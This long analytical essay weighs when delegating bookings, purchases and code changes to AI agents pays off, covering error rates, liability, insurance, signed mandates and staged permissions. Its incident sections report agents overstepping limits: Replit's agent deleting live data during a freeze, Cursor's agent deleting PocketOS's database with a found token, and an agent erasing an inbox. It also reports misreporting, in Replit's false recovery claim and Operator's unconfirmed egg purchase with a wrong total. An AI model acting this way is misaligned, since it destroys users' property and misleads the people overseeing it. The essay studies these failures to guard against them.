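The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the software didn't enforce it. The app also used one database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so an agent experimenting with the app could delete real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own production database. But publishing also applies any change the agent has made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, so a mistaken deletion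 could still reach live data.

Neither Lemkin nor Replit published a figure for the loss, but we can estimate a rough range. If recovering the data took one working day at $45 an hour, the direct cost was about $360. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false report and rebuilt some 2,400 records by hand at ten minutes each, he would have spent 400 hours, at a cost of $18,000. The false report could therefore have made the same deletion 50 times as expensive. For a coding session that saves $150, the break-even error rate is 42% at the lower cost and 0.8% at the higher.

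The Operator incident, in February 2025, was much smaller. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking the agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts, which had his credit cards on file. The agent found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19, which came to $31.43 with delivery, fees and a tip. Fowler had asked only for a search, and he learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. The agent reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68.

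The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Confirmation before payment depended on the agent to ask for it, and no separate control on the card or account stopped the purchase when it didn't.

If the eggs were worth $6 to Fowler, he lost about $25. If the search would have taken him ten minutes, worth $7.50 at the assistant's wage, the break-even error rate is 30%, so an agent that bought unwanted eggs one time in four would still be worth using. Few people would accept that error rate, and they would be right not to, because the agent could have bought something far more expensive with the same card. A buyer should estimate H from everything the agent could do with its access, since a single incident gives only one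 of the values H could take.

### Why incident reports cannot give an error rate

Collections of incidents can't establish an error rate because they include only some of the errors and don't count the tasks agents attempted. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security software, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The error rate would be about 0.02% if those agents had completed a million tasks, and about 0.0002% if they had completed 100 million. Nobody knows the actual number of tasks, or how many other mistakes went unreported.

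The reported cases are also unusual. A deleted database attracts attention, but an assistant who cancels a wrong ticket the same afternoon has no reason to tell anyone. The average cost in a collection of incidents is therefore likely to be much higher than H. The public learned of Fowler's purchase because it happened to a newspaper columnist, and the AI Incident Database's record of it, *Incident 1028*, is based only on that one column.

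The records can also be wrong or out of date. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary written by AI, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. But Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both PocketOS and its hosting company said the data had been restored. An estimate of H based on the OECD entry would therefore be far too high.

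Even the cause of a failure can be disputed. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error. Both may be right, since a person presumably gave the agent that access.

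Incident reports help identify what can go wrong and which safeguard was missing. Fowler's column shows that Operator could skip a confirmation, but OpenAI's 607 test tasks are the better guide to how often that happens.

### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

A buyer can meet the break-even condition by using a more accurate agent or, often more easily, by reducing the cost of its mistakes. For the $400 booking, lowering the cost of a mistake to $40 raises the break-even error rate from 3.5% to 35%. Cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth would give the same margin, but the auditor would need 855 flawless trials instead of 85 to show it.

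The PocketOS deletion shows how much an undo can matter. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. According to the hosting company, Railway, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had found a token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, where the deletion took effect at once.

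The deletion also made the customer's own backups appear to be gone. Railway had separate copies at another site and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing from PocketOS. The disruption lasted 30 hours, mostly because it took so long to reach someone who could undo the mistake. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion and now also delays deleting the backups.

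For code and data, a team needs an earlier version that it can restore, a delay before any deletion becomes permanent, and backups that the agent's login cannot access. Someone also has to practise restoring the backups. The Swedish producers' backup system had failed, so they had to re-edit the whole season from raw footage.

The cheapest way to undo a flight booking is often to cancel it within the cancellation period. US rules require airlines to let customers either cancel within 24 hours of booking for a full refund or hold a fare for 24 hours without paying, provided that they book at least seven days before departure. The requirement applies to airlines, so a travel site may have its own terms. An agent can use the rule by booking directly with the airline, and the assistant can then check the ticket the same day.

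The benefit depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake. Suppose a wrong ticket costs $15 in staff time to correct within 24 hours and $400 afterwards. If the company finds half of its wrong tickets in time, the average mistake costs about $208 and the break-even error rate is 6.7%. If it finds nine in ten, the average is about $54 and the break-even rate is 26%. The true cost will be somewhat higher, because the fare for the right flight may have risen by then. For a trip that leaves in three days, the airline doesn't have to offer the 24-hour period, so the original 3.5% applies.

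A refundable fare costs more but gives more time to correct a mistake. If an agent errs on 2% of bookings, a fare that reduces the cost of a mistake from $400 to $15 saves an average of $7.70 per booking. Paying $60 extra for that fare isn't worthwhile if the only purpose is to guard against the agent's errors, though it may suit a traveller whose plans could change anyway.

Some effects of an agent's action remain after it is undone. Restoring a database doesn't recall the emails an agent sent from it, and a passenger who gets a refund has still missed the meeting.

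### Where the average misleads

Delegation can pay on average and still be a bad risk. Suppose a small travel agency makes 10,000 bookings a year and saves $14 on each, but one booking in 100,000 leads to a loss of $1 million, for example because the agent deletes the customer records. The average loss is $10 per booking, so the agency gains $4 per booking on average. But it has about a 10% chance of such a loss in any year and a 63% chance over ten years. A large airline could absorb the loss, while the agency might go bankrupt and never collect the later savings. Testing wouldn't help much, because it would take about 300,000 flawless trials to show that the risk was below one in 100,000.

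Mistakes also do more harm when they happen together. An airline's agent might handle 500 bookings a day with an error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, staff have about five to correct each day. If the agent instead misreads a new fare rule and gets every booking wrong on one day in a hundred, the long-run error rate is the same, but 500 passengers need help at once, and many will miss their flights before anyone reaches them. H is higher on that day than in any test of individual bookings. A human assistant can misread a rule too, but one person makes far fewer bookings before a colleague notices.

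Late discovery has a similar effect on data. An agent may write wrong values into customer records for weeks without causing an error message. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and finds the fault on the 40th, it has no clean copy. Even if it finds the fault on the 20th day, restoring a clean copy will erase 20 days of correct entries along with the wrong ones. A cost estimate based on faults that engineers found within an hour would be much too low here.

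Other losses have no obvious price. One of Operator's five most serious errors was a medication reminder with the wrong date. Booking the wrong flight can make someone miss a funeral, and an agent that forwards a medical booking to the wrong person cannot make it private again. A company can assign a dollar figure to each of these losses, but the break-even rate will then depend mainly on the figure it chose.

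### Savings against fixed limits

By the formula, a large enough saving can justify almost any risk. Suppose an agent saves $5,000 each time it reorganises a company's live customer records, and a mistake that destroys them costs $500,000. The break-even error rate is 1%. If the company used an agent with half that error rate 100 times a year, it would gain $250,000 a year on average but lose the records about once every two years.

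The alternative is to set a fixed limit on the risk from certain actions, however much delegating them would save. PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane argued after the deletion that destructive operations must require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. SaaStr concluded that agents should never have direct access to live data without explicit, temporary authorisation. OpenAI let Operator make ordinary purchases once the user confirmed them, but barred it from trading stocks and had it refuse banking transactions. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same principle to measurement by keeping safety out of their average reliability score.

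The case for a ceiling is strongest when the formula's inputs are least reliable. Nobody can estimate the loss from a rare disaster well, and an estimate ten times too low makes the break-even rate ten times too high. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so a company's saving can outweigh a customer's loss even if the customer never agreed to the risk. Compensation may answer part of that objection, but it can't restore a destroyed record or undo a missed funeral.

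The formula's defenders can reply that refusing to delegate has drawbacks too. OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious, and it scored only 55% on a standard test for needless refusals, while GPT-4o scored 90%. A ceiling that applies only to agents can also leave the work with people who make the same mistake more often. Someone also has to set the ceiling, and a ceiling of zero would rule out every consequential action, so even its supporters must weigh harms against benefits at some point.

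A company can use both approaches by applying the ceiling to losses that it or its customers could not recover from, and the formula to all other losses. But testing can rarely show that an agent meets a strict ceiling. If the agent does 10,000 tasks a year, keeping the annual chance of a ruinous mistake below one in 1,000 requires a rate below one in 10 million per task, and showing that would take about 30 million flawless trials. The company therefore has to make the mistake impossible, or at least limit the damage it can do.

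Instructions and training do not bring the error rate low enough. Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse, and OpenAI reports that Operator's successor refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. Goldman describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran an agent in a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In her real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction, ignored the requirement to ask first, and deleted everything.

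A login without permission to delete, or a prepaid card with $500 on it, limits the damage even when the agent misreads the request or ignores its instructions. The agent cannot spend more than the $500 on the card. If every wrong booking used up the full $500 and did no other damage, a saving of $14 would still give a break-even error rate of 2.8%, which an auditor can test with 106 flawless trials.

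## Who pays when the agent is wrong, and does compensation make delegation acceptable?

Compensation raises the break-even error rate because the customer bears only part of the cost of a mistake. Suppose an agent saves $14 on a booking and a mistake costs $400. Without compensation, delegation saves money on average if the error rate is below 14/400, or 3.5%. If the company running the agent refunds 90% of the loss, but claiming the refund takes $30 worth of the customer's time, each mistake costs the customer $40 plus $30, or $70. The break-even error rate then rises to 14/70, or 20%.

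The total loss from an error is now $430, slightly more than before, with the company bearing $360 and the customer $70. If the agent errs in 10% of bookings, the customer still gains an average of $7 per booking, but the company pays out an average of $36. Together they are $29 worse off per booking, assuming the agent's fee only covers its running costs. When everyone's losses count, delegation is worthwhile only if the error rate is below 14/430, or about 3.3%.

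The customer may not get the refund, either. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when claims can fail.

| Chance that the claim succeeds | Customer's average loss per mistake | Customer's break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 | 20% |
| 75% | $160 | 8.8% |
| 50% | $250 | 5.6% |
| 25% | $340 | 4.1% |
| The customer doesn't claim | $400 | 3.5% |

A buyer who relies on a refund therefore needs to know who has promised to pay, for which mistakes, and on what evidence.

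### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

Economists who study accident law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. This gives that party a reason to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent.

Full cover can remove the customer's reason to check bookings, a problem insurers call moral hazard. At an error rate of 2%, the $3 check that catches 80% of mistakes saves a customer without a refund an average of $6.40 per booking, more than it costs. With the 90% refund, it saves only $1.12, so a customer who cares only about the money will skip it.

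A company that never pays for its agent's mistakes has less financial reason to prevent them. If the agent makes 100,000 bookings a year, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% prevents 1,000 wrong bookings. A company that refunds $360 for each one saves $360,000 a year and can justify spending up to that amount on the improvement. A company that refunds nothing gains only any benefit to its reputation.

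A smaller refund would keep the customer careful. In this example, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake costs the customer at least $187.50, so the refund could be no more than about $240. But customers who check carefully and still miss an error would also be left with a large loss.

Dividing responsibility by the kind of mistake may work better. Only the customer knows whether "3/4" meant 3 April or 4 March, and a customer who has seen the date spelled out can correct it in seconds. The company is better placed to prevent a duplicate purchase or a misapplied fare rule, since a program can easily check for those. The company might reasonably refund these mistakes in full, and refund a wrong date only if the agent never showed it to the customer.

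### The business that runs the agent

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, had to decide whether an airline was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot wrote that a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

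Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that its website gave the correct rule, and it relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no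 reason to check one part of the site against another. He rejected the tariff argument because the airline had not supplied the relevant terms.

Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. That finding required a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, the customer's reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Moffatt had claimed C$880 but had left out the taxes and charges on the cheaper tickets. Rivers added these to the cheaper fares and awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The order came in February 2024, 15 months after the flights.

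The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an airline's own agent that cancels the wrong ticket, since the customer has even less opportunity to check. The finding also depended on a lack of reasonable care. A company that has audited its agent could argue that it took reasonable care, but the audit could count against the company if it showed a high error rate and the company released the agent anyway. The ruling leaves open whether a suitable contract term would have protected the airline.

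This case is much less helpful to customers who use their own agents. If a customer's agent orders a ticket for the wrong day, the airline has made no false statement and has supplied what the agent ordered. The same was true of the shop that delivered the eggs Operator bought without asking. The customer then has to seek compensation from the bank, the developer or an insurer.

### The bank and the card network

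US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. A charge counts as unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. This covers a thief's purchases, but it may not cover a purchase by an agent that has the cardholder's permission to shop, even if the agent buys the wrong thing.

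Regulation E, the rule for debit cards and bank transfers, protects the customer less. It generally doesn't count a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, this applies even when the person does more than the customer allowed. If someone lends a friend a debit card to withdraw $50 and the friend withdraws $500, the bank doesn't have to replace the money.

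An AI agent with a customer's login is in much the same position as the friend, except that both rules refer to a "person". A court might treat the company behind the agent as that person, or treat the agent as a tool and the customer as the one who made the purchase. Either reading could leave the customer with the loss. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky". Fraud victims already face a similar problem. *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) explains that federal rules protect people whose money is stolen, but not people whom a scammer tricks into authorising a payment.

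Credit card holders can also dispute a charge when the seller didn't deliver what it had agreed to. This helps if the agent orders a ticket for Tuesday and the airline issues one for Wednesday, but not if the agent orders Wednesday when the customer wanted Tuesday. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) covers a banking conference where the difference between credit and debit cards came up. A New York enforcement attorney said there that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

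*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major US banks have told customers they could be financially responsible for what their agents do. California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift liability to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). Until regulators or courts decide, a cautious customer should assume that the bank will refund nothing when an agent misreads a request.

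The card networks have concentrated on making agents' purchases identifiable. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for a particular agent and under conditions the customer has set. A bank can then tell an agent's purchase from a thief's and refuse any purchase that breaks the conditions. But a token can't stop an agent from buying a ticket to the wrong city at a permitted price, and it doesn't determine who pays for the mistake. Visa and Mastercard depend on the banks that issue their cards, and each bank has its own terms. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can more easily offer refunds directly. Whichever network customers use, they should lower their loss in the break-even formula only if they have a written promise that covers an authorised agent's mistakes,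 not just ordinary fraud protection.

### The developer

Developers' contracts usually leave most of the loss with the user. OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe, in the version that took effect in December 2024, limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months. To recover anything, the user still has to show that OpenAI is liable, and the terms offer the service without a guarantee of accuracy.

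Such a limit hardly changes whether delegation is worthwhile when a mistake could be serious. Suppose a software company pays $200 a month for a coding agent under a similar contract, each task saves $150, and a faulty release without a rollback costs $15,000. Even if the developer pays the maximum of $2,400, the company loses $12,600, and its break-even error rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%. The uncompensated loss can be far larger. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that responsibility falls on users.

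The European Union's new Product Liability Directive prevents such contract terms from excluding liability for some kinds of harm. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. To claim compensation, people have to show that a defect in the product caused them damage, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

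The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone whose agent books the wrong ticket normally can't claim for it. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for such purposes. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may be able to recover the cost of restoring them, unless it can restore them from a backup for free. A company whose agent deletes its customer database can't claim under the directive. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

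National contract and negligence law may still cover a financial loss. A traveller in France or Germany might have a claim against the company that sold the agent, but the directive does not make that claim easier to pursue. The directive therefore changes much less for the two running examples than its inclusion of AI might suggest.

### Insurance

Insurance is most useful against rare, large losses. For example, the small travel agency saves $140,000 a year on 10,000 bookings, but each booking has a one in 100,000 chance of losing it $1 million, an average loss of $100,000 a year. If an insurer takes on the risk for $125,000 a year, the agency keeps $15,000 a year instead of an average of $40,000, but such a loss can no longer bankrupt it.

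The insurer first needs to estimate the risk. After 10,000 bookings without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk of one is still about three in 10,000 per booking. An insurer that used that bound to price the policy would have to charge $3 million a year. It could get a tighter estimate by pooling the records of many agencies, but if they all use the same model, one bad update could produce claims from all of them at once.

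Insurers have responded with both exclusions and new products. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses for 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. General liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage, so most would not have paid for a wrong ticket or a deleted database even without these clauses. Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions cover, is more likely to cover a customer's financial loss, but a company should check its policy for an AI exclusion.

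In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering an AI insurance policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers legal claims against a business when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy depends on an audit, because the insurer needs an expected error rate to compare with the actual one. It may pay nothing for ordinary mistakes, because if the audit found an error rate of 1% and the agent later errs in 1% of bookings, it has performed as expected.

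Most single mistakes are too small to insure. A company whose policy has a $5,000 deductible pays the first $5,000 of a loss itself, so it bears the whole cost of a $400 ticket. Before subtracting insurance from the cost of a mistake, a company should check whether the policy covers the agent's actions as well as its statements, and the company's own losses as well as claims by other people.

### Companies that refuse the risk

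Some companies have avoided the question of who pays by banning outside agents. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines banned unauthorised agents from booking flights for travellers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reports that the airline cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules. The ban also covers check-in and account changes, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026).

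The security concern is that an agent needs the customer's login and payment details, which then pass through systems the airline doesn't control. The legal concern, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026), is that passengers must personally confirm at check-in that their bags contain no prohibited items. That is a good reason to keep agents from completing check-in, but it doesn't explain a ban on buying tickets.

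United also has a commercial reason. Cross reports that its chief executive, Scott Kirby, doesn't want agents to become a new intermediary between the airline and its passengers, as online travel agencies did a generation ago. Kirby also says that the volume of flight searches by bots already costs the airline money.

United Airlines' ban on AI agents applies even if the customer approves the agent's actions. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes the new contract, which applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Schlappig adds that the wording is broad enough to affect tools that search for seats bookable with miles.

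According to Cross, United has also reserved the right to cancel reservations that break the rule, so a ticket can be correct in every field and still be cancelled. If United cancelled one in 100 of an agent's correct bookings, and each cancellation cost $400 on average, the average saving would fall from $14 to about $10 and the break-even error rate from 3.5% to 2.5%. The loss would be larger if the airline cancelled on the day of departure. A buyer should therefore count a booking as correct only if the agent had permission to use the booking site, and an auditor should get the airline's consent before testing an agent on its live site.

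Other airlines have chosen differently. Cross reports that Southwest lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and continue to its website, while Delta offers its own assistant and has no arrangement for outside agents to book directly. If an airline's own assistant makes a mistake, the passenger can at least make an argument like Moffatt's, because the airline chose and controlled the software.

JPMorgan Chase has restricted agents in several steps. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, Fortune, 2026) reports that chief executive Jamie Dimon said in October that, for security reasons, the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters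 could not immediately verify the Axios report.

In November the restrictions extended to credit cards. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that JPMorgan blocks purchases when a customer has given an agent the card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payment company Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a single-use virtual card, but merchants say it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

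Refusing outside agents makes sense for a company that would have to pay for the mistakes of agents it hasn't tested. United can't know the error rate of every agent that might visit its site, and the careless ones would probably cause most of the disputes. But refusing them all also blocks the careful agents, and it protects the company's own sales channels whether or not outside agents are dangerous. Senator Warner's office (2026) proposes a compromise for large online platforms in its summary of a draft AI AGENT Act. The Federal Trade Commission could authorise independent bodies to certify consumer agents, and could require a platform that runs its own agent to give competing agents equivalent access. Certification would give a company a reason to trust some agents and not others, if the certifier measured error rates as well as security.

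### Proving what the customer authorised

Anyone who claims compensation has to show what the customer authorised and what the agent did. Moffatt's screenshot showed the chatbot's exact words. Air Canada lost its argument about the contract because it never produced the terms. It also offered no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted the figure Moffatt had heard on the phone.

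An agent's purchase is harder to reconstruct. The bank records the amount and the seller, but it may have no record of what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS notes in its account of the banking conference. The airline knows what the agent ordered but not what the customer asked for. The agent's developer may have the whole conversation, but it has an interest in the outcome if it might have to pay.

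A signed purchase mandate closes part of this gap. It is a digital record of the customer's permission that the seller and the bank can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, describes one way to do this:

1. The customer gives the agent a request, and the software turns it into a structured record with details such as the route, dates and highest price.
2. The customer approves the record on a phone or computer, which signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, and any later change to the record makes the signature invalid.
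3. The agent finds a flight, and the seller supplies a signed statement of exactly what it is offering and at what price.
4. If the customer is present, the customer signs this final offer too. If not, the agent can buy only within the limits of the earlier record.
5. The seller and the bank keep the signed records with the payment.

Suppose the customer signs a mandate for a refundable ticket to San Francisco on 3 April costing no more than $400. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket, comparing the mandate with the airline's record proves that the agent exceeded its authority. A program could make the same comparison before payment and stop the purchase, which is better for everyone than a refund.

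The record can also defeat a claim. If the agent misread "3/4" and the customer signed an offer for 4 March without noticing, the mandate is good evidence that the customer approved the wrong date. It doesn't prove that the customer understood the offer, or that the agent described it accurately. An agent could tell the customer that a fare was refundable and then present an offer that makes it non-refundable in the small print. The signed record should therefore include the text the customer saw on screen, and the operator should also keep the transcript. A vague mandate, such as one that permits "a convenient flight", gives neither side much to rely on.

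Companies that use coding agents need an equivalent record. It should contain the engineer's request, the approved version of the change, the agent's commands, and the permissions its login had at the time. The company should store it where the agent can't alter it and keep it until the deadline for any claim has passed. Without it, the main evidence may be the agent's own account, which can be wrong, as Replit's agent was about whether the deleted data could be recovered.

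### Is compensation enough?

Compensation may make delegation acceptable for many bookings. If an agent buys a $400 ticket for the wrong day, but the company replaces it the same afternoon and pays for the customer's time, the customer has lost almost nothing. People already accept this arrangement when they send a parcel or pay by card, although parcels go missing and thieves steal card numbers. Compensation also lets customers who can tolerate mistakes choose a cheaper agent with small refunds, while others pay more for full cover. If the company still makes a profit after paying refunds, that is some evidence that the agent does more good than harm.

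Compensation can make delegation acceptable only if it makes up for the loss, and money can't do that for a missed funeral or for data nobody can recreate. A court could put a price on either, but the customer might never have accepted that price beforehand.

Customers also leave many small losses unclaimed. If a mistake costs $40 and the company refunds 90%, a customer who spends $30 worth of time on the claim gains only $6, even when success is certain. Unclaimed losses leave customers less protected and weaken the company's incentive to prevent mistakes. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had misled ten customers in the same way and only Moffatt had pursued a claim. The airline would have paid an average of C$81 per mistake, while each mistake cost a customer about C$651. An airline that looked only at its payouts would have spent far too little on correcting the chatbot. Automatic refunds would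 largely solve this, since the company can often detect the mistake in its own records.

A guarantee also depends on the company having enough money to honor it. A start-up's agent might make 100,000 bookings a week, with a guarantee of $360 per mistake. If a faulty update makes the agent misread dates in 10% of bookings and nobody notices for a week, the start-up owes $3.6 million. If it has $2 million, it can pay customers little more than half of what it promised. It could honor the guarantee while mistakes were rare, but not when many customers claimed at once. A buyer can ask for insurance or money held in a separate account, but should check that the amount would cover a bad week.

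The objection is hardest to answer when the mistake harms someone who never agreed to use the agent. If an intruder copies customer records through a login that a coding agent left open, the customers may not learn of the theft for months, and may then be unable to prove which later fraud it caused. A contract between the company and the agent's developer helps them only if it provides money they can claim.

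A company deciding whether to delegate should therefore use the total loss in the break-even formula, including losses to other people. For the $400 booking with a refund, that gives a limit of about 3.3%, although the customer alone could tolerate 20%. Compensation can then determine who bears the remaining losses, without justifying more of them.

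## Which checks should precede which permissions?

A company can widen an agent's permissions in steps: work in a copy of the system, shadow runs on real requests, action with a person's approval each time, action within a spending or access limit, and finally unattended action. The possible loss grows with each step, so the evidence has to get stronger. Before running any trials, the company should decide which tests the agent must pass to enter each step and which results would lead the company to withdraw a permission. Otherwise people who want the agent to succeed will be tempted to relax the tests when it narrowly fails.

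Each permission should cover a specific kind of action, because an agent can be ready for one and not another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) ranks twelve kinds of action, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Opening a proposed code change is reversible, merging it into the main code is only partly reversible, and the paper classes releasing it to production as irreversible. A refundable ticket resembles the paper's example of a trade within a cancellation window, and a non-refundable one resembles a completed payment. Other things being equal, the paper rates an agent that reads data without supervision as less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click. A booking agent might therefore search for flights unattended, buy refundable tickets up to a limit, and need approval for everything else.

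The table gives one possible sequence. The numbers of trials follow from the break-even examples, in which a correct booking saves $14 and a wrong non-refundable one costs $2,000.

| Permission | What to test first | Who grades | Trials for the booking agent | What withdraws the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a copy | Whether the agent can reach live data, real cards or stored passwords | Security staff | One attempt at every known route | Any route to the live system |
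| Shadow runs | Results on test tasks in the copy | Programs, with people checking a sample | 93 with at most one error (rate below 5%) | A prohibited action |
| Approval each time | Orders prepared in shadow runs | Staff who don't know which order is the agent's | 108 without an error (below 2.75%) | Too many wrong proposals, or approvers who miss planted errors |
| Action within a limit | Proposals for refundable tickets, before anyone corrects them | Staff other than the approver | 106 without an error (below 2.8%) | Too many errors in a batch, or an attempt to get round the limit |
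| Unattended action | Proposals for non-refundable tickets, before anyone corrects them | Staff or an outside auditor, using the airline's records | 427 without an error (below 0.7%) | Too many errors in a batch, or one very costly error |

An agent that makes too many errors goes back one step. If it gets a new model, tool or set of instructions, it goes back to the copy, whatever step it has reached, because the old results no longer apply.

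### Tests in a copy and shadow runs

Auditors should check the test environment first, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's live data had started out in one. They should log in as the agent and try to reach the live database, a real payment card and any stored passwords from there.

The booking agent can then work in an airline's test system with fake cards, and the coding agent can repair old bugs in a restored copy of the code. A random sample of tasks gives the error rate. Hsu and colleagues would add tasks meant to provoke failures, such as requests outside the agent's job, broken tools, conflicting instructions and commands hidden in outside material. They also set "floors", conditions the agent must meet however good its average is. One floor for a coding agent is that it never attempts a catastrophic action during the test.

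In its shadow runs, the booking agent looks up real fares and prepares an order for a real customer, while an employee handles the same request as usual without seeing the agent's order. If the two orders differ, either or both may be right, so a second employee judges them without knowing which one the agent prepared. The company should also check a sample of the orders that match, because the agent and the employee may have misread a date such as "3/4" in the same way. A travel agency that makes 10,000 bookings a year gets 108 requests in about three working days, but it should spread the runs over several weeks to include busy days and fare changes.

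The coding agent gets each new bug report at the same time as the engineers and writes a fix that nobody merges. After the engineers finish their own fix, they run their new tests on the agent's fix, and a colleague reviews both without knowing who wrote which.

A shadow agent usually can't question the customer. If it needs a detail such as the customer's preferred airport, the company has to record the agent's question and have the employee ask it. Otherwise, the run will measure only how well the agent guesses. Shadow runs also stop before the payment, so the company has to test declined cards and duplicate purchases in the copy of the booking system.

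### How often does a person's approval catch a mistake?

Companies depend heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use. Of these, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well such supervision works. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong and visibly failing the automatic checks in two, and wrong but passing them in the other two. The researchers call this last case a silent defect. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, and the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

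Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%), though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, which could lead to such misses at work.

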